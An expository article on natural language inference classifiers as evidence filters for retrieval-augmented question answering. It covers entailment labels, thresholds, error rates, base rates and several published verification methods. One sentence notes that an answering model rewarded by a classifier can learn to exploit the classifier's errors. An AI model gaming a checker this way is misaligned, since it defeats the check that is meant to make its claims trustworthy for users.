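# Natural language inference models as evidence filters for grounded answers

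## How an entailment classifier judges whether a passage supports an answer

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one piece of text establishes another, rules it out, or leaves it open. Researchers in language technology took it up in the early 2000s, largely as a general test of how well a program handles meaning. It has since become useful in question answering, where a system that answers from documents needs to check whether a document it has found supports its answer. An NLI model can serve as an evidence filter, which keeps the passages that support the answer and discards the rest.

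### Retrieval-augmented generation

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a design that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training, which goes out of date and comes without sources, so RAG adds a search. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word chunks and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that a question and the chunks likely to answer it lie close together. For each question, their system fetched the few chunks with the closest vectors and gave them, along with the question, to a language model, which wrote the answer. Medical systems today search guidelines, textbooks and journal abstracts and use much larger models, but they follow the same steps.

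Closeness to the question is a poor guide to whether a passage supports an answer. A passage about the right drug and the right disease will lie near the question whether or not it contains the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, criticize earlier research for using the word "relevant" for everything from a passage that contains the answer to one that merely shares its topic. Passages that only share the topic can lead a model to a wrong answer. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, asked a model who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It answered correctly from memory but incorrectly when given a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a different character, Cooper Barrett.

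Such passages are common, at least in medicine. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), medical experts reviewed the top 16 passages for each of 200 medical questions. They counted a passage as relevant if it supported, even partly, at least one statement that a correct answer had to contain. Only 22% of the passages met that standard, and for 31% of the questions none did. The language models did not filter out the irrelevant passages either. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cited on average 2.6 irrelevant passages per question and 1.8 relevant ones. The 22% figure is for one search tool, MedCPT, and another might do better, but it seems very unlikely that any search by closeness would make checking unnecessary.

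### Premise, hypothesis and label

In NLI the text taken as given is the premise, and the statement under test is the hypothesis. For an evidence filter the premise is the retrieved passage, and the hypothesis is the question and its proposed answer, joined into a single statement. Take this invented passage as the premise:

> In a 24-week trial, 400 adults with type 2 diabetes took either velmitrin or a placebo. HbA1c fell by an average of 0.9 percentage points in the velmitrin group and did not change in the placebo group.

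There is no such drug as velmitrin. HbA1c is a real blood test, which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Each of the three NLI labels fits one of these hypotheses:

- *Entailment* (the premise establishes the hypothesis): "Velmitrin lowered HbA1c in adults with type 2 diabetes."
- *Neutral* (the premise leaves it open): "Velmitrin lowered HbA1c in children with type 2 diabetes."
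- *Contradiction* (the premise rules it out): "In this trial, velmitrin left HbA1c unchanged in adults with type 2 diabetes."

A filter keeps the passage if it entails the answer and discards it if it contradicts the answer or is neutral. The neutral case is easy to mistake for support, since a claim about children can differ from a claim about adults by a single word, and a search by topic would return the same passage for both.

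NLI uses a looser standard of entailment than formal logic. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true. Even the claim about adults fails that test, because the fall in HbA1c could have been a fluke. NLI's standard comes from the Recognising Textual Entailment contests, which began in 2005. The guidelines for a later round, NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011), give the usual wording: a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The definition assumes an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge.

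Korman, Mack and colleagues show in *Defining Textual Entailment* that logical entailment is the wrong standard for this task. It is too strict because it blocks the step from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France", since Paris might have belonged to another country. It is also too lax, because a text that contradicts itself entails everything, and a page of axioms entails theorems that no ordinary reader could derive from it. They also reject "most likely true" as the standard. If a text says that John bought one ticket in a raffle of a million, any reader will infer that he most likely lost, but the text leaves the result open. They propose instead that a text entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be justified in inferring the hypothesis itself, and not merely its probability. This distinction often matters in medicine, where a trial may make it likely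 that a new patient will benefit without establishing that he will.

Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment depends on which group the typical reader belongs to. They point out that "Ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green" entails "FeSO4·7H2O is green" for a chemist but for hardly anyone else. Similarly, a doctor can infer "Velmitrin improved blood sugar control" from the passage because doctors know what HbA1c measures, but a patient who has never seen the term has no grounds to infer it.

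### The people who wrote the examples

An NLI model learns its standard for entailment from its training examples, most of which have come from two large collections. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes one of them, the Stanford corpus SNLI. To build it, the researchers hired about 2,500 people through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk. Each worker saw a photograph's caption, but not the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested animals outdoors, puppies chasing a stick, and pets sitting on a couch. The finished corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs.

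Photographs were a good choice because they settle whether two sentences describe the same event. Labels are unstable when this is unclear. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying that a boat sank in the Pacific and another saying that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Two captions of one photograph describe one scene, so a worker could safely assume that they referred to the same event. Nothing guarantees this for retrieved documents. "A trial found no effect of velmitrin on HbA1c" contradicts the invented passage only if both refer to the same trial, and different trials do disagree. A filter can ignore the difference because it discards the passage either way, but a system meant to warn users of conflicting evidence has to distinguish contradiction from neutrality.

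*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, which applies the same method to 433,000 pairs drawn from ten kinds of English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. In MultiNLI, an entailed sentence had to be necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise was true, a contradicting sentence had to be necessarily false or inappropriate, and a neutral sentence had to be neither. In both projects, other workers then relabelled a sample of the pairs. All five people who judged a pair chose the same label in only about 58% of cases, though a majority nearly always agreed.

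MultiNLI's text is not much like a medical journal's. Its premises average 22 words, and Williams and colleagues avoided sources too difficult for untrained annotators. MedNLI, a later corpus, takes its premises from clinical notes. In *A question-entailment approach to question answering*, Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman (2019) doubt that NLI's definitions carry over to practical search. Their example is someone looking for cold medications for a 30-year-old woman. General advice on cold medications would serve her well, but if the hypothesis mentions her age, a strict reader might well label that advice neutral.

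### From two texts to three probabilities

Most classifiers of this kind follow the pattern that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out in *BERT*. BERT is an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors but does not generate text. It takes the premise and hypothesis together as one sequence of word fragments, with a special marker in front and another between the two texts. Each fragment starts as a vector that records what it is, its position and which text it belongs to. The network then revises these vectors layer by layer, and at every layer each fragment can draw on every other fragment in either text. The vector for "children" in the hypothesis can therefore change in response to "adults" in the premise. This is the main difference from the search step, which turns the question and passage into vectors separately and compares them only at the end.

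After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector of the opening marker, which training has turned into a summary of the pair. It multiplies this vector by three rows of weights, one for each label, to get three scores. In the smaller BERT the vector has 768 numbers, so the part specific to NLI has only 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights, on top of a network of 110 million, though training on NLI pairs adjusts the whole network. The larger BERT chose the right label for 86.7% of MultiNLI test pairs in 2018. *DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli*, a successor of ordinary size hosted by the company Hugging Face, reaches 90%.

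The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three results. Suppose the classifier gives the velmitrin passage and the claim about adults scores of 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Label | Score | e to the power of the score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
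| Entailment | 2.0 | 7.39 | 7.39 / 10.48 ≈ 0.71 |
| Neutral | 1.0 | 2.72 | 2.72 / 10.48 ≈ 0.26 |
| Contradiction | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 / 10.48 ≈ 0.04 |

The filter compares the entailment probability with a threshold. Yoran and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which would keep this passage because its probability is 0.71. A threshold of 0.8 would reject it. For the probability to reach 0.8 with the other two scores unchanged, the entailment score would have to rise from 2.0 to about 2.5.

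Some programs use no threshold and take the label with the highest score. With three labels, this rule can accept a passage whose entailment probability is only 0.4. The order of the scores also varies between models. DeBERTa-v3-base-mnli gives entailment, neutral, contradiction, whereas a related model, Hugging Face's *nli-deberta-v3-large*, begins with contradiction. If a programmer switches from the first model to the second but still reads the first score as entailment, the filter will keep passages that contradict the answer.

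Softmax guarantees only that the three scores are positive and add up to one, so an entailment score of 0.71 doesn't necessarily mean that 71 out of 100 such passages support their answers. Checking whether the scores match real frequencies and choosing a sensible threshold both require labelled examples of the kind of text the filter will process.

### Two kinds of error

A filter makes a false acceptance when it keeps a passage that does not support the answer, and a false rejection when it discards one that does. In the worked example, the passage supports the claim about adults, so the threshold of 0.8 produced a false rejection. If the claim about children had received the same three scores, a threshold of 0.5 would have produced a false acceptance, and 0.8 would have prevented it. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Reducing both requires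 a better classifier or a better premise.

The two errors affect the user differently. After a false acceptance, a parent may read that velmitrin works in children, with a reference to a real trial. The reference makes the error more persuasive, and only someone who opens it and notices the word "adults" will catch the mistake. After a false rejection, the system has to search again, answer from memory or report that it found nothing, and the user misses a sourced answer that was available.

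Kim and colleagues measured citations rather than filter errors, but their results give some idea of the size of these effects. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B cited a relevant passage for a statement, the statement was correct 93.8% of the time, compared with 85.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97.1% and 95.2%. Irrelevant passages may also turn up more often for hard questions, so they may not account for the whole difference. A false rejection loses the benefit of a supporting passage. When the models found and cited support for a required statement, they were more likely to include that statement than they had been without retrieval, by 3.5 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6.4 for Llama.

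NLI models have tended to wrongly reject contexts more often than they wrongly accept them. Joren and colleagues tested an 11-billion-parameter model, published in 2022, on 115 deliberately difficult pairs of question and context. Its precision was 0.938 and its recall 0.726, meaning it wrongly accepted 3 contexts and wrongly rejected 17. Some of the 17 rejections were arguably not model errors, because the model had to test one particular answer, while the human labels recorded whether the context supported any plausible answer.

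Both kinds of error concern whether the passage supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. As Korman and colleagues observe, "The moon is made of green cheese" entails "The moon is made of cheese", and nobody has to believe either statement. If the velmitrin trial was fraudulent, the passage still entails the claim about adults, and a filter that keeps it has made no mistake. A true answer can also fail the test. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) includes the question of who plays the bad guy in the television series *The Good Place*. The answer, Ted Danson, was right, but the passage said only that he plays Michael, without indicating that Michael is the villain, and the NLI model rejected the answer.

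### Where the filter sits

If a filter runs before the system writes an answer, there is no answer to put into a hypothesis, so the test has to change. Joren and colleagues ask whether the context is sufficient, meaning that some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model from 2024, judged this correctly in 93% of their 115 cases after seeing a single example. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on their experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages before the answering model saw them. Filtering alone helped on some medical exams but not on others. Combined with a rewritten search query, it raised Llama's accuracy on one of the exams, MedMCQA, from 52.8% without retrieval to as much as 64.8%.

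A filter that runs after the answer is generated has a complete hypothesis to test. Chen and colleagues studied this arrangement, in which one model proposes an answer, an NLI model tests it against the passage, and the system can decline to answer when the entailment probability is low. The drawback is that the system must first produce an answer that it may then discard.

The last option is to use the classifier to train the answering model, rewarding it for claims that its sources entail. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) did this for medical questions in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* The answering model can then learn to exploit the classifier's errors, which is a further risk besides letting bad passages through.

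## Checking a proposed answer against its passage

Chen and colleagues investigated whether an NLI model could catch a question-answering system's mistakes. They trace the idea to Harabagiu and Hickl in 2006. A similar attempt in 2013 had gone badly, possibly because the entailment systems of the time were weak. By 2021 the classifiers were far better, and much of the remaining difficulty was the input format. A classifier trained on MultiNLI takes two short statements, whereas a question-answering system has a question, an answer of a few words and a document of any length. Chen and colleagues therefore used two models to rewrite the classifier's inputs, one for the hypothesis and one for the premise.

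### Turning the question and answer into a statement

The pipeline begins with a question-answering (QA) model that copies a few words from the passage as its answer. Chen and colleagues trained a version of BERT to do this on Natural Questions, which pairs real users' questions with Wikipedia articles. T5, a language model that turns one text into another, then combines the question and answer into a hypothesis. In the example from *The Good Place*, the question of who plays the bad guy and the answer "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place."

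That conversion only swaps "who" for a name, and hand-written rules could do it. *Improving Retrieval-Based Question Answering with Deep Inference Models* (2018) sorted questions into 36 types, with about four rules each, which was enough to turn "Which is the most successful team in the NFL?" and "LA Rams" into a statement. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Demszky, Guu and Liang, 2018) shows that other questions are harder. To join "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" to "Trader Joe's", a program has to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy" and supply the missing "to". The paper's rules produced "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958", while its neural network, trained on human-written statements, chose "on". The network reproduced a human version word for word in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 30% to 54%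 for the rules. This is a strict measure, because most statements have several good wordings.

Demszky and colleagues showed the people who wrote those training statements the question and answer but not the passage, so that they would not add details missing from the question. This precaution is important for a filter because a hypothesis with wording taken from the passage is easier to entail than the answer it is supposed to represent.

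T5 learned from the same collection and still made mistakes. Given the question "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the useless answer "Mike Pence", it wrote "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". A passage may well entail that statement, and the filter would then accept an answer that doesn't address the question. With long questions, T5 sometimes copied the question and left out the answer. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati (2022), in *Using contradictions improves question answering systems*, met this problem with conversion models of every size they tried. Forcing the model to include the answer often produced nonsense, so as a workaround they added the answer to the end of any statement that contained fewer than half of the answer's words.

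### Making the answer's sentence stand alone

Chen and colleagues limited the premise to the sentence that contains the answer. If the premise were a whole article, a classifier trained on MultiNLI's short premises might perform poorly, and a person checking its output would have to read the whole article. But a sentence taken out of its document loses information. The one that mentions Danson begins "The series focuses on Eleanor Shellstrop" and never names the series, so a second T5 model rewrites it to begin "The series The Good Place focuses on".

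This kind of rewriting is called decontextualization. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, require that a reader can interpret the new sentence without any context and that it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original was in context. In an article on Croatia at the World Cup, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" needs the team's name in place of "their" and the name of the competition. Other edits expand a surname to a full name, delete a word such as "therefore" or add background. In the training data, annotators judged that 31% of the Wikipedia sentences could stand alone as they were, 60% could do so after edits and 9% could not be made to stand alone.

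Two of the researchers compared 100 rewrites by their best model with rewrites by annotators, and judged 67.5% of the model's and 78.5% of the annotators' to be sufficient and correct. The model's failures were mostly missing edits, and it very rarely invented facts. Omissions are the better kind of error for an evidence filter, because a missing detail usually leads to a false rejection, while an invented one could lead to a false acceptance.

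Medical text is likely to be harder. Choi and colleagues found that crowd workers struggled with medical and mathematical articles, and their dataset covers topics that need little background knowledge. In the velmitrin passage, for example, the sentence reporting that HbA1c fell "in the velmitrin group" mentions neither adults nor diabetes, both of which are in the sentence before. If the rewriting model adds "with type 2 diabetes" but omits "adults", the premise does not establish the claim about adults, and it lacks the one word that conflicts with the claim about children.

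In the Danson example, both rewrites succeed, and the answer is rejected because the passage does not include the fact that his character is the villain. A user who followed the citation could not have confirmed the answer.

### How well the classifier did

The simplest test used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes many questions the passage cannot answer. Chen and colleagues used a classifier trained only on MultiNLI, where it was 90.2% accurate. On the unanswerable questions, the classifier rejected 78.5% of a QA model's proposed answers, labeling them neutral or contradiction. On the answerable questions, it accepted 82.5% of the annotators' answers. One unanswerable question asks which naval base fell to the Normans. The classifier rejected the QA model's answer, Dyrrachium, which the passage describes as a naval base that fell to the Byzantines.

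A much simpler check is to search the passage for the answer's words. On the 115 difficult cases that Joren and colleagues assembled, this search was 80.9% accurate, only slightly less accurate than their 11-billion-parameter NLI model at 82.6%, though the NLI model made fewer false acceptances. The word search would be useless in Chen and colleagues' pipeline, because the QA model copies its answers from the passage and the words are always there.

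In their larger experiment, Chen and colleagues let the system choose which questions to answer. They ranked questions by confidence, kept the highest-ranked ones, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap between the proposed and correct answers. The test covered five datasets, four of them new to the QA model. On the 20% of questions where it was most confident, the QA model alone scored 81.6. Combining its confidence with the entailment probability in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on 100 examples, raised the score to 87.1.

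Without the QA model's confidence, classifiers trained only on NLI or fact-checking data were much worse verifiers, although the MultiNLI one beat the QA model on SQuAD 2.0 and on a version of SQuAD with misleading text added. To close the gap, the researchers ran the Natural Questions training set through their pipeline and obtained 191,000 new pairs. A classifier trained on these pairs did about as well alone as the QA model, and slightly better with MultiNLI pairs mixed in.

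A weakness of those new pairs is that they count as entailed whenever the QA model's answer was correct, whether or not the sentence supported it. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognize plausible answers as well as good evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that their classifier had not simply turned into another QA model, since the MultiNLI pairs still helped, but this does not rule out that it partly learned to recognize plausible answers.

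Joren and colleagues later used a similar formula to combine a model's confidence in its own answer with a label for whether the context was sufficient. Among the questions the system chose to answer, the share it got right rose by 2 to 10%. There was no gain for the small model Gemma 27B on the Musique dataset, where it was right only 18.4% of the time and the fitted formula gave the sufficiency label no weight. Refusing every question with insufficient context would have been simpler, but the leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by inference from fragments or by lucky guesses. A strict filter discards those correct answers unless the system can fall back on answering without retrieval.

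Chen and colleagues also tested the MultiNLI classifier with each rewriting step removed in turn. Both steps helped on average across the five datasets. But on Natural Questions and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the full context worked better than the single rewritten sentence, presumably because the needed fact was sometimes in another sentence. Keeping more of the document brings back the problem of length, which other research has studied.

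### The 300 errors

The researchers then read 300 of their best classifier's errors, 100 each from Natural Questions, SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA, and sorted them by cause. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These are the totals over the three datasets.

| Cause | Accepted an answer marked wrong | Rejected an answer marked right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake by the entailment model | 26 | 109 | 135 |
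| Wrong context | 0 | 67 | 67 |
| Insufficient context | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| Faulty or incomplete answer key | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Answer cut at a different point | 23 | 0 | 23 |
| Sentence rewriting | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Question conversion | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| All causes | 80 | 220 | 300 |

The two rewriting steps account for only 18 errors. Fewer than half of the 300 are plain mistakes by the entailment model, and four-fifths of those are rejections. In one, the premise stated that Henry Flagler built a railroad along Florida's east coast and that towns grew and farmland was cultivated along the line. The classifier rejected the claim that the towns and farmland resulted from the railroad's development. It made the opposite mistake with a question about the brother of Daryl, a character in *The Walking Dead*. The question misspelled his name as "darrell", the QA model proposed "Daryl", and the classifier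 accepted Daryl as his own brother.

"Wrong context" means that the QA model gave the right answer from a sentence that does not support it. For example, when asked who developed the central processing unit, it answered John von Neumann, which matches the answer key. But the sentence it relied on says only that von Neumann distributed a report on the EDVAC, an early computer, and does not mention a processor. The classifier rejected the answer, and the experiment counted this as an error because it scored every verdict against the answer key. An evidence filter should reject answers that their source sentences do not support, so for this purpose all 67 of these rejections are correct.

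The answer keys also account for 49 of the 80 acceptances. In 26 cases the key was wrong or left out an acceptable answer, and in 23 the proposed answer differed only in where it began or ended, such as "Branson" for "Branson, Missouri". A filter's designer would want to keep these 49 verdicts and the 67 involving wrong contexts, a total of 116 out of 300.

The 31 cases of insufficient context are less clear. In one, the passage about the Swedish duo Roxette opens by naming its two members and mentions their song "It Must Have Been Love" only later. The classifier received only the opening sentence and was right not to infer from it who sang the song. But the document supports the answer, so the filter as a whole wrongly rejected it.

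TriviaQA had 42 wrong contexts, Natural Questions had 23 and SQuAD 2.0 had only 2. SQuAD's question writers worked from the passage, whereas TriviaQA's documents come from a search and may contain the right name without supporting the answer. Retrieval-augmented systems also get their passages by searching, so a filter should have plenty of such cases to catch. Models newer than those of 2021 still have this problem. *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* (2026) finds right answers with unsupported reasoning under noisy retrieval and trains models specifically to avoid them. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) treats correct answers with unsupportive citations as a failing separate from factual error.

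No entailment test can detect a related failure, in which the cited document supports the answer but played no part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document to cite. An NLI filter can reject a document that merely mentions Berlin, but it will rightly accept one that states that Berlin is the capital.

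### How base rates affect the accepted passages

If about half of the passages support their answers, a filter that accepts 82.5% of good answers and rejects 78.5% of bad ones is right about four times in five when it accepts an answer. When fewer passages support their answers, the filter lets through more bad answers, and they make up a larger share of what it accepts.

Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all passages that support the answer. The filter wrongly accepts 100% − 78.5% = 21.5% of the others, so the share of accepted passages that really do support the answer is

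0.825*b* / (0.825*b* + 0.215(1 − *b*)).

For 1,000 passages this gives, approximately:

| Base rate | Supporting passages accepted | Other passages accepted | Share of accepted passages that support the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 413 | 108 | 79% |
| 30% | 248 | 151 | 62% |
| 10% | 83 | 194 | 30% |

At the 22% base rate that Kim and colleagues found for medical searches, about 52% of the passages the filter accepts would support the answer. That is a large improvement on 22%, but still only about half. The filter's rejections are more reliable. At a base rate of 10%, about 98% of the passages it rejects do not support the answer. For 90% of accepted passages to be supporting ones at that base rate, the filter would have to accept only about 1% of non-supporting passages, down from 21.5%, while still accepting 82.5% of supporting ones.

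Retrieving more passages does not necessarily help. If a system retrieves five passages and none of them supports the answer, the filter still has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.785⁵) of accepting at least one. This assumes that its errors are independent, but errors on five passages about the same topic will not be quite independent.

This is an illustration rather than a forecast. The 82.5% comes from annotators' answers and the 78.5% from a QA model's, while a filter in use would check only the system's own answers. SQuAD 2.0 also contains many near misses like the Norman naval base, and a classifier would probably reject plainly irrelevant passages more often than these.

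Base rates also distort reports of how well a system cites its sources. A developer might run a checker over a system's citations and publish the share it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that this share is too high when the true share of good citations is low, and too low when it is high. With the figures above, the change from too high to too low comes at a true share of about 55%. If 10% of the citations were good, the checker would accept 27.6% of all the citations.

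If both error rates are known, the bias can be removed by subtracting the rate of wrong acceptances from the observed share, then dividing by the difference between the acceptance rates for good and bad responses. An observed 39.8% becomes (0.398 − 0.215) / (0.825 − 0.215) = 0.30. In practice, the error rates have to be estimated from examples that people have labelled. Lee and colleagues consider a checker that accepts 90% of good responses, rejects 70% of bad ones, and accepts 30% of a very large test set. They calculate that it takes about 200 labelled examples to estimate the corrected share with an interval less than 10 points wide.

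The correction depends on error rates that match the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against measuring them on one model and reusing them for another, because the corrected scores can then rank the two models in the wrong order with high apparent confidence.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends comparing checkers by the plain average of the two success rates, here (82.5% + 78.5%) / 2 = 80.5%. Guessing scores 50%. Because the average does not change with the base rate, a user cannot judge from it how far to trust an accepted passage.

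### Using contradiction to rule answers out

Chen and colleagues rejected answers labeled neutral as well as those labeled contradiction. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati tested whether the contradiction score was useful by itself. On nine multiple-choice datasets they turned each option into a statement, scored it against the passage, and chose either the most entailed option or the least contradicted one. With their largest classifier, the least contradicted option was correct 76.6% of the time on average, compared with 74.5% for the most entailed option.

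That lead comes from a single dataset, CosmosQA, where contradiction scored 59.3% and entailment 36.2%. Averaged over the other eight datasets, entailment is slightly ahead, at 79.3% to 78.7%. Entailment probably does worse on CosmosQA because the dataset tests commonsense conclusions, which often go beyond what the passage establishes. Even the right option may then not be entailed, while some wrong options still contradict the text.

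Adding NLI scores helped only slightly once the QA model's own confidence was available. Accuracy was 84.1% with confidence alone and 84.6% with both NLI scores added. On seven other datasets, where the model had to copy its answer from the passage, adding the entailment score helped more than adding the contradiction score. For the most confident 20% of questions, F1 rose from 72.8 to 75.0 with entailment and to 74.2 with contradiction.

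Choosing the least contradicted option makes sense when one of the options must be right, but an evidence filter has no guarantee that any proposed answer is right. A filter that only looked for contradictions would keep the claim about children, because the velmitrin passage does not contradict it. Wrong answers also do not reliably produce contradictions. Demszky and colleagues describe a passage that gives a score only as negative. The passage contradicts "10" as the exact score, even though it does not give the exact score and neutral might therefore seem the natural label for any proposed answer. For this reason, they labelled their converted pairs only as entailed or not entailed.

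Fortier-Dubois and Rosati suggest that checking for contradiction could be useful in medicine, where a system may be unsure that a source supports a statement but can at least check that the source does not refute it. This seems reasonable as an extra safeguard, but it is far too weak a reason to show a patient a citation, because almost any passage on another subject would pass.

### Judging two texts with respect to a question

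The Danson hypothesis has the question built into it. This works for an answer of a few words, but a modern system may write several paragraphs, only some of which the source supports. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the checker the question, or query, as a third input. Under ordinary NLI, "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park". With the query "Where is Jack?", the label becomes entailment, since both sentences put him in the park.

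The researchers converted four existing datasets to this format, producing 21,655 examples, and tested five general language models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over the five models, when the prompt included a few worked examples. The last column shows the share of labels that the researchers confirmed in a small manual check.

| Source of the examples | With the query | Without the query | Labels confirmed |
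|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (image descriptions) | 69.2% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| RobustQA (conflicting documents) | 64.8% | 57.8% | 93.9% |
| RAGTruth (answers from retrieved text) | 72.6% | 67.8% | 81.8% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 79.8% | 59.5% | 84.3% |

Removing the query hurt performance on every dataset, and most on the biographies, where the same two texts appear with 28 different queries on average. For example, a model-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty gets his profession right but his date of birth wrong, so the correct label depends on the query. The loss was smallest on RAGTruth, where the hypothesis already answers the query and largely reveals it. Evidence filters usually check answers of this kind, so they would probably gain less from seeing the query than the biography results imply.

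The best result on any dataset was 82.6%, by Gemini 1.5 Pro on the biographies, where the researchers agreed with only 84.3% of the labels they checked. They checked just 51, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the model and how many from wrong labels. RobustQA's labels are much cleaner, so there is less doubt about its best score, 68.1%. All five models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

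Canby and colleagues also tried a shortcut, in which the model answered the query from each document separately and then compared only the two answers. This scored 58.8% on RAGTruth, against 72.6% for judging the documents together. Comparing only the answers can remove context needed to match them. For example, if one text says that the only girl in the class won the track meet, and the other says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it, a reader needs the second text to see that the answers "the only girl in the class" and "Charlotte" refer to the same person.

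The verifier in *SAGE* (2026), a system that answers questions about ancient Chinese documents, splits a proposed answer into atomic claims and judges each one using the question, the page and the evidence collected so far. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted, insufficiently supported or not applicable. If the main claims lack support, it records whether the answer is missing evidence or should be rejected.

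## Discarding retrieved passages that do not entail the answer

Chen and colleagues let their system decline to respond when it rejects an answer. Yoran and colleagues instead discarded the passage and had the model answer without it. They wanted retrieval to help when a passage is relevant and to do no harm when it is not.

### Answering twice

The method needs no access to the language model's weights, so it works even with models that a developer can only query. It has four steps:

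1. The language model answers the question once with the retrieved passage in its prompt and once without.
2. The program joins the question to the answer written with the passage. This is the hypothesis, and the passage is the premise.
3. BART-Large, a network with 407 million weights trained on MultiNLI, gives the pair an entailment probability.
4. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system returns the answer written with the passage. Otherwise it falls back on the answer written without it.

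Chen and colleagues rewrote each question and answer as a statement, whereas this program puts the two side by side. MultiNLI's hypotheses are mostly ordinary statements, so the classifier wasn't trained on this format, which may cause some of its errors.

In the *General Hospital* example, the premise is the passage about the actor who plays Cooper Barrett, and the hypothesis combines the question of who plays Jason with the answer "Steve Burton". Yoran and colleagues expect the label "contradiction", but "neutral" fits the usual definitions better, because knowing who plays Cooper doesn't settle who plays Jason. The filter discards the passage under either label.

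The fallback answer has no source, and nothing checks it. Even a perfect filter of this kind would only stop retrieval from making the system worse than the model's memory. Llama-2-13B, the 2023 model in the main experiments, answers 29.6% of Natural Questions correctly from memory. The method also requires a model that will answer without a source. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 18.6% of questions when Joren and colleagues gave it retrieved text, and every question when they gave it none. With such a model, each rejected passage would lead to a refusal, which may well be the better outcome in medicine.

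### Questions that take several steps

To find out where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, a system must first find out who he was. For questions like this, the model writes an intermediate question, the system searches for it, and the model answers it. These steps repeat until the model reaches the final answer. The filter takes all the retrieved passages together as the premise and tests whether they entail each intermediate answer and the final one. If any answer fails, the system discards the whole chain and returns the answer the model wrote without retrieval.

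This strictness is justified because unhelpful passages often cause errors in the intermediate steps. Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the model was right without retrieval but was automatically scored as wrong with a low-ranked or random passage. On 2WikiMQA, whose questions spell out their steps like the one about Isabella's father, 68% of the errors from low-ranked passages were in intermediate answers. On StrategyQA, where the model has to work out the steps for itself, as in "Can Arnold Schwarzenegger deadlift an adult Black rhinoceros?", 77% of the errors were in the intermediate questions. The all-steps rule is better suited to catching wrong answers than wrong questions, because a pointless question still passes if its answer is well supported.

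The rule can discard many good chains when the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose the classifier accepts each supported step 85% of the time and its errors are independent. The rule then keeps 0.85² ≈ 72% of good two-step chains, 61% of three-step chains and 0.85⁴ ≈ 52% of four-step chains. To keep 85% of good four-step chains, the classifier would have to accept about 96% of supported steps. In practice the steps share a premise, so the errors probably cluster and the rule keeps somewhat more good chains than these figures suggest.

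Discarding the whole chain when any step fails reduces false acceptances. If the classifier accepts 85% of supported steps and, as Chen and colleagues' results imply, 21.5% of unsupported ones, a chain with three supported steps and one unsupported step passes about 13% of the time (0.85³ × 0.215). A milder rule might redo only the failed step and any later steps that depend on it.

### Results on five datasets

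The experiments used 500 questions each from Natural Questions, 2WikiMQA and StrategyQA, the 120 multi-step questions in Bamboogle, and the 286 estimation problems in Fermi, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received. The passages came from a Google search of Wikipedia. Each was the top result, a low-ranked result (ninth on average), or the top result for a different question, which served as a random passage.

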